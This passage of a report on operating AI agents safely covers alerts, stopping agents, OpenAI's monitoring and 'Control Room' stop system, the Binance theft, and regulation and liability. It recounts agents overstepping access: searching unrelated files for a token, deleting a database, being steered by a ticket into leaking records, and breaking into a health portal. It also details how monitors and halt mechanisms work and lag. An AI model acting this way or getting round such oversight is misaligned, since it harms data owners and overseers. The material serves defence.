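The comparison is harder when an agent runs a script, because one tool request can produce hundreds of calls and somebody has to work out which calls belong to it. An attacker who controls the agent's software can also make the comparison unreliable by writing false entries in the agent's log.

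### Noticing that something is wrong

The most useful alerts are for events with few innocent explanations, such as a call with no matching tool request or a call to a tool that isn't in the registry. A company can also leave a decoy credential that grants no access in a file the agent has no reason to read, and set an alert for any attempt to use it. The agent at PocketOS searched unrelated files for a token, so a decoy might have exposed it before it found a real one.

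Software that learns an agent's normal behaviour and flags departures from it can catch problems nobody wrote a rule for, but it produces many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of the infrastructure agent's 8,000 monthly calls, that is 80 false alarms. If eight calls a month are dangerous and the software catches all of them, only one alert in 11 is real. The engineer who reads the alerts may soon stop checking them carefully, as happens with familiar permission prompts. It would be better to use the software to choose which runs to review the next morning, and to wake somebody only for clearer signs of danger.

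OpenAI monitors its own models more closely than most organisations that deploy AI agents can. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. An organisation that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity and has to rely on the calls the model makes.

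### Stopping an agent, in order

Once an alert looks real, the response should follow a written order:

1. **Stop the agent.** Cut off its access to the model and suspend its process. Suspending is better than deleting, because the process's memory and temporary files may show what it was doing.
2. **Revoke its credentials and any it issued.** The log should list every key, account and permission that the agent created. Revoking only the agent's own token leaves those working.
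3. **Stop its sub-agents.** Cancel the jobs they and the agent have queued or scheduled.
4. **Preserve the logs.** Turn off automatic deletion and copy the relevant entries to a place where the people handling the incident can't change them.
5. **Restore the data.** Do this only after the first three steps, or something may delete the data again.
6. **Reissue access.** Create new credentials once the company knows the cause and has revoked all the old ones.

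If the agent's credentials appear to have been stolen, responders should revoke them before stopping the agent, because a thief can still use them to call the server directly after the agent stops. If two people are on call, one can stop the agent while the other revokes the credentials.

The on-call engineer should be able to take the first three steps without asking anyone. An unnecessary stop usually delays some tickets, which is much less harmful than missing an attack. A few jobs, such as moving a database to a new server, are dangerous to interrupt. The registry entry for an agent that does such work should state whether to stop the agent immediately or after its current step.

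### What stopping the model leaves running

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to track every job that runs a model on its research infrastructure, including agents in training and evaluation. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends it the job's identifier. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the authorisation step caches recent approvals for a short time. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

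If Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back. A deploying organisation that copied this design would be unable to use any of its agents whenever its stop service failed. That seems acceptable for agents that can change production systems, as long as staff can do the work by hand in the meantime. An agent that only reads disk usage could keep running.

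A company that rents its model can get a similar effect by revoking the key the agent uses to call the model. Each agent needs its own key, because revoking a shared key would stop every agent that uses it.

Either way, the model can no longer choose new actions, but the consequences of its earlier ones continue:

| What the agent leaves behind | Why it keeps working | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
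| An access token | The server checks the token, not whether the model is running | Revoke it, or block the agent at each server |
| A deletion in progress | The database does the work itself | Cancel the command on the database |
| A scheduled job | The server starts it at the set time | Disable the job |
| A sub-agent | It runs its own loop with the model | Stop it separately |
| A new key or account | It may carry a different name | Find it in the log and revoke it |
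| A message to another agent | The other agent will read it later | Remove it from the queue |

Revoking a token may also have no immediate effect. Many servers check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. To reject it sooner, a server can check the token with the issuer on every request, which takes time and makes the server dependent on the issuer, or it can receive a list of blocked tokens.

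### How many calls a delay allows

An agent that makes two calls a second can make 70 calls in 35 seconds and 28,800 in four hours. The delay before it halts includes the time a person or an automated system takes to detect the problem and decide to stop the agent, and the time the order takes to reach every system involved, which engineers call propagation.

Take OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts, assume that a person needs five minutes to decide, and add the 35 seconds:

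| Stage | Time | Calls at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Decision | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Propagation | 35 seconds | 70 |
| Total | 35 minutes 35 seconds | 4,270 |

Halving the halt time would prevent 35 calls, while halving the time to an alert would prevent 1,800. The real total could be higher, since OpenAI counts its 30 minutes from when a concern surfaces, which may be some time after the first harmful action. It could also be much lower, because 30 minutes is an upper target and, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI's monitor can pause a high-risk job directly, without waiting for a human decision.

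Revocation takes as long to propagate as its slowest route. Suppose a thief has a 15-minute token issued just before the company revoked the agent's access, and the servers don't check for revocation. The model may halt within 35 seconds, but the thief can keep using the token for 15 minutes. The total is then 50 minutes, or 6,000 calls.

The number of calls an agent makes is a rough guide to the damage. Stopping an agent quickly works well when it is slowly corrupting thousands of records, because most of them are still intact when the stop takes effect. It would not have saved the database at PocketOS, which the agent needed only one request to destroy. A company can't rely on stopping an agent in time to prevent an irreversible action, so the server has to refuse or delay such actions.

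### Measuring the delays in a drill

Few companies know their own figures, but a drill can measure them in an afternoon. An engineer has a test agent do something forbidden but harmless, such as using a decoy credential, and notes four times: the action, the alert, the order to stop, and the last call that any server accepts. The web shop's results might look like this:

| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
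|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The forbidden action | The alert reaches a person | 6 minutes |
| Decision | The alert reaches a person | Somebody orders the stop | 11 minutes |
| Propagation | The order to stop | The last accepted call | 16 minutes |

At two calls a second, the agent can make 3,960 calls in those 33 minutes. The remedy depends on what caused the delay. If the decision took 11 minutes because the on-call engineer was trying to reach the agent's owner, the company can give the engineer written authority to act alone. If one server kept accepting a 15-minute token, it needs a list of blocked tokens.

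A small program can find the last accepted call by making a harmless request every second with each of the agent's credentials until every server rejects them. The test agent should also start a sub-agent, schedule a job for ten minutes later and create a key for itself, because responders forget these. All the servers need synchronised clocks. If two clocks differ by five seconds, an investigator could put ten calls in the wrong order.

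The company should repeat the drill without warning at night, when the people who designed the procedure are asleep. It should also switch off the stop service during one drill to check whether agents lose access when it fails. Drills interrupt work and can cause an outage if the test agent shares a credential with a real one, although discovering the shared credential would be useful.

### Restoring data and returning access

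The company can use the log to decide what to restore and from what time. Suppose an agent deletes orders between 2:00 and 2:12 a.m., and nobody notices until 8:00. Returning the whole database to its state at 1:59 would bring back the deleted orders but lose six hours of new ones. It is better to restore the 1:59 version as a separate copy, look up the deleted rows in the log, and copy only those back. Without the log, somebody would have to compare the two databases row by row.

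Restored systems may still contain the cause of the incident, such as a malicious instruction in a ticket or in the agent's saved notes, so the engineer should check both before restarting the agent. Restoring systems also doesn't undo a leak. If the agent leaked records, the log's main use is to show whose records it read, which the company needs to know if it has a duty to notify those people.

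The agent should then return with new credentials, narrower permissions where possible, and the supervision it had at an earlier stage. A company should revoke all the old credentials before it issues any new ones, even though this means a longer interruption, to avoid the gap that Aqua Security left when it replaced its credentials gradually.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Binance published an initial report on 3 November, which Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes at length. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds some technical details and notes that the findings are preliminary. Together they give this sequence, with times presumably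 all in UTC:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, who works on the wallet systems, installs a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance notices, replaces the computer and changes the credentials |
| September | Engineer B, who is looking for a new job, downloads a coding test from a fictitious company. It installs malware on B's work computer |
| 20 October | The attackers use B's computer and an internal AI tool to get into the computers of A and a second wallet engineer, C. They find a token on A's computer that can deploy containers |
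| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | The attackers log in to C's computer, deploy a container with A's stolen credentials and run a malicious script |
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five wallets send 233.46 million units of the currency XRP to the attackers |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer goes through |
| 30 October, 00:10 | Binance finishes revoking the attackers' permission over one of the wallets |

The script gave the attackers access to the service that signs transactions. A few hours after the theft, Binance wrote in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence of a leaked private key. The attackers apparently didn't need one because they could get the service to sign for them, and a credential broker has the same weakness.

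### Why the transfers continued after the alarm

After an internal alert about large transfers, Binance moved to suspend withdrawals, but the last theft came 3 hours and 51 minutes after the first. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that suspending withdrawals could not stop all the unauthorised transfers, and that Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations.

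According to Radar Digital, the attackers used EIP-7702, a mechanism on Ethereum, one of the networks Binance uses. It lets an account delegate some of its rights to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The attackers created these delegations while they had access to the signing service. They could then move assets without going through Binance's withdrawal system, so switching that system off did not stop them. Cancelling a delegation required a new signature from the wallet, and Binance had deliberately spread its signing across several parts. That design protects against the theft of a single key, but it also meant that no single key could cancel the delegations at once.

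This is the problem of credentials created with other credentials, on a very large scale. Suspending withdrawals is like stopping the model, and the delegations are like keys that an agent created while it was running. Binance had to work out how to revoke the delegations during the theft. A drill with one test delegation would probably have shown beforehand that there was no procedure for this.

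According to The Straits Times, the attackers used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account. A program making two calls a second could submit 50 requests in 25 seconds, before even a 35-second halt took effect. A fast halt would therefore not have been enough, and the signing service would also have had to refuse unusual delegations or hold them for approval.

### Which credentials Binance withdrew

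Binance withdrew credentials three times. In June it changed all of Engineer A's credentials, which was right but incomplete. Constantin (2026) points out in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers had already learned what A did and who A's colleagues were. A company can't revoke that knowledge, but it can reduce what the exposed people's computers hold. Yet in October A's computer again contained a token that could deploy a container near the wallets.

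During the theft, Binance revoked the authorisation of the affected address and removed the permissions that the attackers had created. Muncaster reports that it afterwards withdrew engineers' credentials and tokens, replaced the affected devices, and rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted, though not necessarily returned. Binance is covering its customers' losses itself.

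A shorter token lifetime might not have stopped the attackers. They found the deployment token on 20 October and used A's credentials nine days later. A 15-minute token would have expired by then, but they controlled A's computer and could probably have waited for a new one. Keeping the token in a broker and requiring a second person to approve deployments near the wallets would have been stronger protection.

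### What the AI tool contributed

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that only one step of the attack was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other methods: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. Security teams have dealt with each of these methods for years, and the attackers used them both to get in and to carry out the theft.

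Midway through the attack, the AI tool helped the attackers get from Engineer B's computer to those of two wallet engineers, one of which held the deployment token. According to the timeline in Constantin's article, the attackers used the tool to reach the developers' systems and stolen credentials to reach the wallets. The article's opening goes further than this timeline by saying that they used the tool to take control of the wallets.

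This result is the only evidence of what the tool could reach, which included, directly or indirectly, the computers of two people with access to wallet systems. The published accounts don't identify the tool or its permissions, or establish whether it was an AI agent that ran commands, a chat assistant with access to shared files, or something else. It is also unclear whether the attackers gave it instructions, planted text for it to read or stole a credential from it.

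The most important missing detail is whose permissions the tool used. If B already had access to the other engineers' computers, the tool only saved the attackers some effort, and an ordinary remote-login program would have worked as well. If the tool had access that B lacked, it was a confused deputy, and a server that checked both B's permissions and the tool's would have refused the request. Binance's decision to rebuild the tool's access controls suggests the second explanation, but a careful company would probably do that after any such intrusion.

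In either case, a good log could have given Binance nine days' warning. An entry for 20 October that named the tool, Engineer B and two wallet engineers' computers should have stood out, particularly if it had no ticket number. After Binance caught the June infection, the next alarm in the published timeline came from the transfers on 29 October.

Employees can also shorten detection time if they have no reason to keep quiet. Segal observes that an employee who suspects a fake interview must admit to job hunting to report it. He has no information that this happened at Binance, but he suggests that companies promise not to punish anyone who makes such a report. Such a promise takes almost no effort, and an early report from Engineer B in September could have come before the attackers touched the AI tool.

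## What laws, standards and official guidance require

After an incident, a company may have to notify a regulator, sometimes within a day, and show that it had reasonable controls beforehand. Most of the laws that impose these duties are older than AI agents and don't mention them, but the laws still apply because an agent is software that the company has chosen to run on its own systems.

Laws are binding, and a regulator can fine a company that breaks them. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. For example, card companies impose the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, by contract, so the web shop has to keep audit logs for twelve months if its own systems handle card numbers. Official guidance is advice, but a company that ignored it may have trouble justifying that after an incident.

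### The joint guidance of May 2026

NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) dates the joint guidance to 1 May 2026 and names the six agencies that wrote it. Two are American, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The others are the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort the risks of agents into five classes:

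| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its work needs, or someone impersonates it |
| Design and configuration | A component gets broad access, or a system checks permissions only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, misleads people or follows an attacker |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools |
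| Accountability | Nobody can work out which agent or decision caused the outcome |

The agencies' structural example begins with a small flaw in how several agents share work. The agents keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce false output, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread to neighbouring agents. In the accountability example, several agents jointly approve a payment in error. Each agent makes only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so the company can't explain the result or show that it followed the rules.

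The classes overlap a good deal. The agencies list their procurement agent example under privilege, but the attack in it also relied on a compromised tool and on logs that looked normal. The list is more useful for reminding reviewers what to check than for classifying incidents.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to handle agent security within their existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline. In practice, the existing incident response team would also handle incidents involving agents, and agents would appear in the same risk register as servers. An appendix to the guidance lists basics to have in place first, including threat modelling and a tested incident plan. The approach seems right, but the agencies concede that the relevant standards are immature, so existing frameworks will need additions.

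The guidance from the six national agencies has no legal force. It sets no deadlines or penalties, and CISA (2026) announced it as "actionable recommendations". It contains more than 100 recommended practices but doesn't rank them or provide a test for meeting them, so nobody can certify a company against it. It may still matter in court or before a regulator, because European law requires security that takes account of the "state of the art", and the guidance is reasonable evidence of what that was in 2026. A company that departs from it, for instance by using agents for more than low-risk work, should record its reasons when it does so.

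### What NIST had published by December 2026

NIST writes standards and guidelines that US federal agencies often must follow and private companies can adopt. Its work on agents has moved slowly, and much of what suppliers might call "the NIST standard" does not exist yet.

The concept paper on agent identity came out on 5 February 2026, with comments open until 2 April. In it, Booth and colleagues proposed a laboratory project that would use commercial products to apply existing identity standards to agents, and would produce a practice guide. The project would cover only agents inside a company. Agents from outside, such as one a customer sends to shop for them, would be left to a later project.

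*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. Kotz summarises comments from two industry coalitions, which asked for durable logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August, draws on the responses to warn against familiar bad habits, such as giving agents people's credentials and relying too much on human approval. It also describes a less obvious risk, which is that some protocols let an agent ask its user for missing information, and an agent could use this to ask for a password.

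NIST argues in the post that the remedies are mostly existing identity standards. Several readers replied that an agent with a valid identity and valid permissions can still drift from its task. Their concern is reasonable, but it is compatible with NIST's argument, because a company can't check whether an agent kept to its task without knowing which agent acted.

Also in February, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three pillars as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Companies can take part in this programme of work, but it contains no requirements for them to comply with.

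The control overlays would probably be the most useful output for an auditor. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified" sets of controls, which the joint guidance lacks. Two of the five proposed overlays concern agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together. On 2 December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only the August 2025 concept paper and an outline for predictive AI.

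The project's name changed in October because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Searches for these documents may need both terms.

| Date | Publication | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Concept paper on control overlays | No draft overlay for agents |
| 5 February 2026 | Concept paper on agent identity | Demonstration project still planned |
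| 27 August and 27 October 2026 | Two blog posts on agent identity | Explanations, not standards |
| October 2026 | Practices for incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, voluntary |
| 9 November 2026 | Classification of attacks on AI, including agents | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series of posts in October. The November draft, which NIST (2026) announced in a bulletin, mainly provides common terms for attacks and their remedies.

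NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) comes closest to finished guidance on agents. It sets out ten practices, including drills, rapid shutdown and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but "may also apply" to those that deploy them. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. This definition excludes prompt injection, because an attacker gave the instruction. A company that adopts it needs a second category for hijacked agents, or its incident statistics will leave them out.

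In a comment under NIST's August post, one vendor already describes its product as "remarkably NIST compliant". A buyer who hears such a claim should ask which NIST document the vendor means and whether it is final.

### The AI Act and agents

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it places few duties on most infrastructure agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, which are not a separate legal category. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Agents that deal with people fall under transparency rules that have applied since 2 August 2026, so the web shop's support agent should not let customers think they are writing to a person.

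The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems. In infrastructure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals list water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as examples, and exclude components used only for cyber security. An agent that restarts servers or installs patches is therefore probably not high-risk, even at a power company.

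An agent that can override a pressure alarm may well count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A company that gives a general-purpose agent that job can also become the agent's "provider" in law, with many more duties than a user. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines about these boundaries until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), and operators with borderline cases should check the final version.

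The European Union amended the AI Act through a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), so older summaries of the Act give the wrong dates. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended Act doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's model is a significant change. A new model can alter what the agent does, so a company would be unwise to assume that replacing it leaves the exemption intact.

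Once these duties apply, an organisation using a high-risk agent will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Open-source agents are not exempt from the high-risk rules (see the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, 2026).

The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a new annex of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. An assessment body uses the code to state that it is qualified to examine such technology, and the code creates no duty for a company that runs an agent.

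### Security duties that already apply

The law firm Steptoe describes EU regulation of agents as overlapping layers of existing law. For an agent with infrastructure credentials, three laws on data and security usually matter more than the AI Act.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost every organisation in the EU that handles personal data and requires security appropriate to the risk. It doesn't mention agents or least privilege, but a company would struggle to defend giving an agent every customer record for a job that needs only disk-usage figures. The company normally remains responsible as the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. A vendor that hosts the agent is normally a "processor" and needs a contract with specific terms. A model provider that receives log entries containing customers' names is usually a processor too.

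Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes accidental loss or destruction as well as theft. If an agent mistakenly deletes the only copy of customers' bookings, the company has had a breach even if no outsider saw the data.

NIS2, the EU's second directive on network and information security, applies to organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health, cloud services and online marketplaces, generally those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. Each member state writes it into national law, so details vary. The directive requires access control, an inventory of assets, backups, supplier security and incident handling. Senior managers must approve these measures and oversee them, so a board can't leave decisions about what agents may access entirely to engineers.

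The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. For these firms, it replaces NIS2's rules on risk management and reporting with more specific ones. A firm must limit access to what approved functions need, control changes to its systems, test its backups and keep a register of its technology suppliers. An agent that deploys software at a bank comes under the bank's change-control procedure, even if the procedure doesn't mention agents.

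A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers companies that make software and connected devices. For a high-risk AI product, meeting that law's security requirements also counts towards meeting those of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly concerns an agent's supplier, but a customer can ask for the supplier's declaration of conformity.

### The United States and Singapore

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR or NIS2, so an organisation's duties depend heavily on its sector. A bank must notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred, even if no attacker was involved. A hospital whose agent leaks unprotected records of 500 or more patients has up to 60 days from discovery to notify them and the health department.

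Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and equip users to act responsibly. It is voluntary, and the binding duties come from general law. Under Singapore's data protection act, an organisation must notify the regulator within three calendar days of assessing that a breach is notifiable.

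Most of the documents that discuss AI agents in detail are voluntary. The binding ones mostly don't mention agents, so a compliance officer who searches the law for the word "agent" could wrongly conclude that there are no duties.

### What an auditor would ask for

No official text supplies a ready-made audit for agents, but the general duties match the controls fairly well:

| Duty | Main EU sources | Control for agents | Evidence |
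|---|---|---|---|
| Know what systems you run | NIS2, DORA | Registry of agents and credentials | A comparison with live credentials, with every mismatch explained |
| Limit access | GDPR, NIS2, DORA | Permissions limited to the task | Permissions exported from the server, and a forbidden test request that it refused |
| Show who did what | GDPR, DORA | Own identity, delegation and protected logs | Log entries traced back to an agent, a person and a ticket |
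| Recover data | GDPR, NIS2, DORA | Backups the agent can't delete | A dated restore test, and a failed attempt to delete a dummy backup |
| Control suppliers | GDPR, NIS2, DORA | Contract terms and a list of components | The contract, and a test of cutting off the agent without the vendor |
| Test security | GDPR, NIS2, DORA | Joint check with planted faults | The faults found and missed, with repair dates |
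| Handle and report incidents | GDPR, NIS2, DORA | Alerts, revocation and drills | Measured delays, and draft notifications |
| Oversee high-risk AI | AI Act, from December 2027 | Approval by a trained person | The person's name and training, and six months of logs |

The evidence column mostly contains results, because a written policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it. An auditor should also collect some of the evidence directly from the server, since the team that runs the agent may export the permissions it believes are set rather than the actual ones.

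Samples give less assurance than people tend to expect. If an auditor checks 25 randomly chosen tickets from a year's work and finds no unauthorised action, up to 11% of that year's tickets could still contain one, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the infrastructure agent, which handles 2,400 tickets a year, that would be about 270. A program can compare every log entry with the agent's permitted actions, so the auditor can examine the unusual cases and test the program itself.

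Certificates are mainly useful for assessing suppliers. ISO/IEC 27001 certification shows that an organisation has a system for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows that it has one for managing AI. Neither shows that a particular agent is safe. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a supplier's controls. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report is more informative because the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period of months. Buyers should first check the scope of any certificate or report, because a valid one can exclude the service that hosts the supplier's agents.

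### One leak under two laws

Suppose the web shop has 300 employees and lets other traders sell through its site. It is then an online marketplace under NIS2, and the GDPR applies to its customer records. At 18:00 on Friday 4 December 2026, an unusual change to a report job triggers an alert. By 20:00, the on-call engineer has confirmed that an attacker used a ticket to steer two agents into sending out 40,000 customer records.

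| Due by | NIS2 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 5 December, 20:00 | Early warning: is the cause probably malicious, and could other countries be affected? | Nothing yet |
| Monday 7 December, 20:00 | Notification: severity, impact and technical signs of the attack | Notification: what happened, roughly how many people and records, likely consequences and remedies |
| 7 January 2027 | Final report, including the root cause | No fixed final report, but missing details must follow without undue delay |

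The two notifications usually go to different authorities. The NIS2 final report is due a month after the main notification, so the 7 January deadline applies only if the shop sends that notification on the Monday. If the leak puts customers at high risk, for example of fraud, the GDPR also requires the shop to tell them without undue delay.

Both clocks start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and both run through the weekend. European data protection regulators take awareness to mean reasonable certainty that a breach has affected personal data, which here means 20:00, when the engineer confirmed the leak. They also expect a prompt investigation, so leaving the alert until Monday would not buy more time. The GDPR doesn't specify what happens if only a monitoring agent has read the alert. Counting from 18:00 would be safer and costs the web shop only two hours. (The European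 Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the GDPR's 72 hours to 96, so a company should check the current text when it writes its procedure.)

The shop must state in the early warning whether it suspects malice, so the engineer will need the agent's conversation log as well as the server's log. Suspected malice also affects whether NIS2 requires a report at all. For online marketplaces, a suspected malicious compromise of the service's data counts as a significant incident, which must be reported. If the agent had sent the records out by mistake, the leak would have to meet another threshold, such as affecting more than 5% of the marketplace's users in the EU. Under the GDPR, the shop would almost certainly have to report 40,000 leaked records whether or not the leak was malicious.

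If a vendor runs the agent, the vendor may discover a leak first. The GDPR requires a processor to tell its customer "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours, so the contract should set one. Twelve hours would be reasonable for an agent that can read customer records.

A bank with the same leak would follow DORA instead of NIS2 and have less time to report it. It would have to send the first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If it classified the leak at 22:00 on Friday, it would have to file by 2:00 on Saturday. A bank therefore needs someone on call who is authorised to file, as well as the engineer who stops the agent. When a DORA deadline falls on a weekend, most other financial firms, including ordinary payment companies, can wait until noon on the next working day.

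## Policy disputes over liability, disclosure and access to critical systems

Existing notification laws cover a company's own incidents reasonably well, but they don't determine who pays for the damage, and they apply much less to agents that get into other people's systems. Governments also haven't decided whether agents should be used in power grids and hospitals.

### Who should pay for an agent's damage

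When an agent with valid credentials deletes the wrong database, up to four parties may share the responsibility. They are the deploying organisation, the vendor that sells the agent, the developer of the model inside it, and the infrastructure provider whose server carried out the deletion. (One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon made Kiro, used it and owned the cloud service it disrupted.)

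Legal economists often look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. If that party pays, it has a reason to take the precaution next time. The US judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in 1947. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is lower than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss:

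*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a hosting company has 10,000 customers that run agents. Each customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing a database through an agent's mistake, and the average loss is €50,000. The expected damage is 10,000 × 0.001 × €50,000 = €500,000 a year.

| Precaution | Who takes it | Cost per year | Damage prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep deleted databases for a week | The hosting company | €100,000 | 90%, or €450,000 |
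| End the agent's run when a login fails | The agent's vendor | €50,000 | 30%, or €150,000 |
| Narrow each agent's credentials | 10,000 customers, at €400 each | €4 million | 80%, or €400,000 |

These figures are invented, but a safeguard that one company builds for all customers will usually cost far less than one that 10,000 customers must each set up. The value of each precaution also depends on the others. Once the hosting company keeps deleted databases, only €50,000 of damage remains. The vendor's change would prevent about €15,000 of that, which is less than the change costs. A court could therefore face the awkward task of judging the vendor's negligence by what the hosting company had done.

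Customers also differ widely from the average. One with a €10 million database has an expected loss of €10,000 a year, so skipping narrower credentials to save €400 would be careless. The hosting company cannot know which customers are in this position.

The best argument for making the deploying organisation pay is probably that it chooses the agent, grants the permissions and gets the benefit, and only it knows what its data is worth. Amazon takes roughly this view when it attributes the Kiro outage to a misconfigured role. If somebody else always paid, customers would have little reason to limit an agent's permissions. But a customer can't restrict an access token if the provider offers only broad ones, and it can't rewrite the vendor's software.

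The vendor decides which files the agent reads by default, when it asks for approval and what it does after a failed login, so holding the vendor liable would discourage risky defaults. But customers can switch safeguards off, as some Claude Code users do, and a vendor shouldn't be liable for harm caused by settings that customers changed themselves.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, gives the main reason for holding model developers responsible: they can see more of their models' capabilities and behaviour than anyone else. The government ordered the review after an OpenAI agent broke into a health statistics portal. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the resulting proposals include a "failure to prevent" offence.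 A company would commit it if it developed a model that engages in harmful conduct and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

Developers can influence how their models behave, since some models cheat far less than others in Gray Swan's test. But a developer doesn't know what a customer's credential gives access to, and the same command can delete a junk file or the only copy of the customer's bookings. A developer that publishes its model for download also can't correct the copies afterwards.

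The infrastructure provider controls the last step before the damage. Jer Crane demands that servers require a confirmation no agent can complete, which in effect puts the duty to prevent damage on the provider. Railway added a delay to API deletions after the PocketOS loss, which suggests that the precaution was practical. But a delay doesn't prevent a leak, and a server can't detect that a customer didn't want a permitted deletion.

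No single party is the cheapest avoider in every case:

| What happened | Who could usually have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| A deletion took effect at once because the provider offered neither a delay nor a narrow token | The infrastructure provider |
| An agent leaked records that its job didn't require | The deploying organisation |
| An agent searched unrelated files for a token after a login failed | The agent's vendor |
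| A model attacked an outside system during its developer's own tests | The model developer |

### Dividing the duties

A court or a contract needs something more definite than "whoever could have done it most cheaply". In May 2026, Singapore brought together researchers, AI companies and government bodies to discuss AI safety. The report that followed in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a division of duties for agents:

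| Party | Limiting access | Identity and records | Security testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No separate duty | Announce significant changes to the model | Attack the model before release |
| Agent developer | Limit permissions to the current task and check tool calls before they run | Build the systems that issue credentials and keep logs | Attack the whole agent, repeatedly |
| Deploying organisation | Fit the limits to its own setting and require fresh approval for anything outside them | Manage credentials until they expire, and protect the logs | Test its own tools and connections |
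| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments with restricted files and network access | Tie credentials to the environment they belong to | Offer vulnerability scanning |

This division of tasks fits the cheapest-avoider test fairly well, because it generally gives a task to the party that can do it once for many customers and leaves the deploying organisation with tasks that depend on local knowledge. Treating the agent developer and the model developer as separate parties was sensible, because a company that builds an agent on someone else's model can check every tool call, while the model's developer usually can't.

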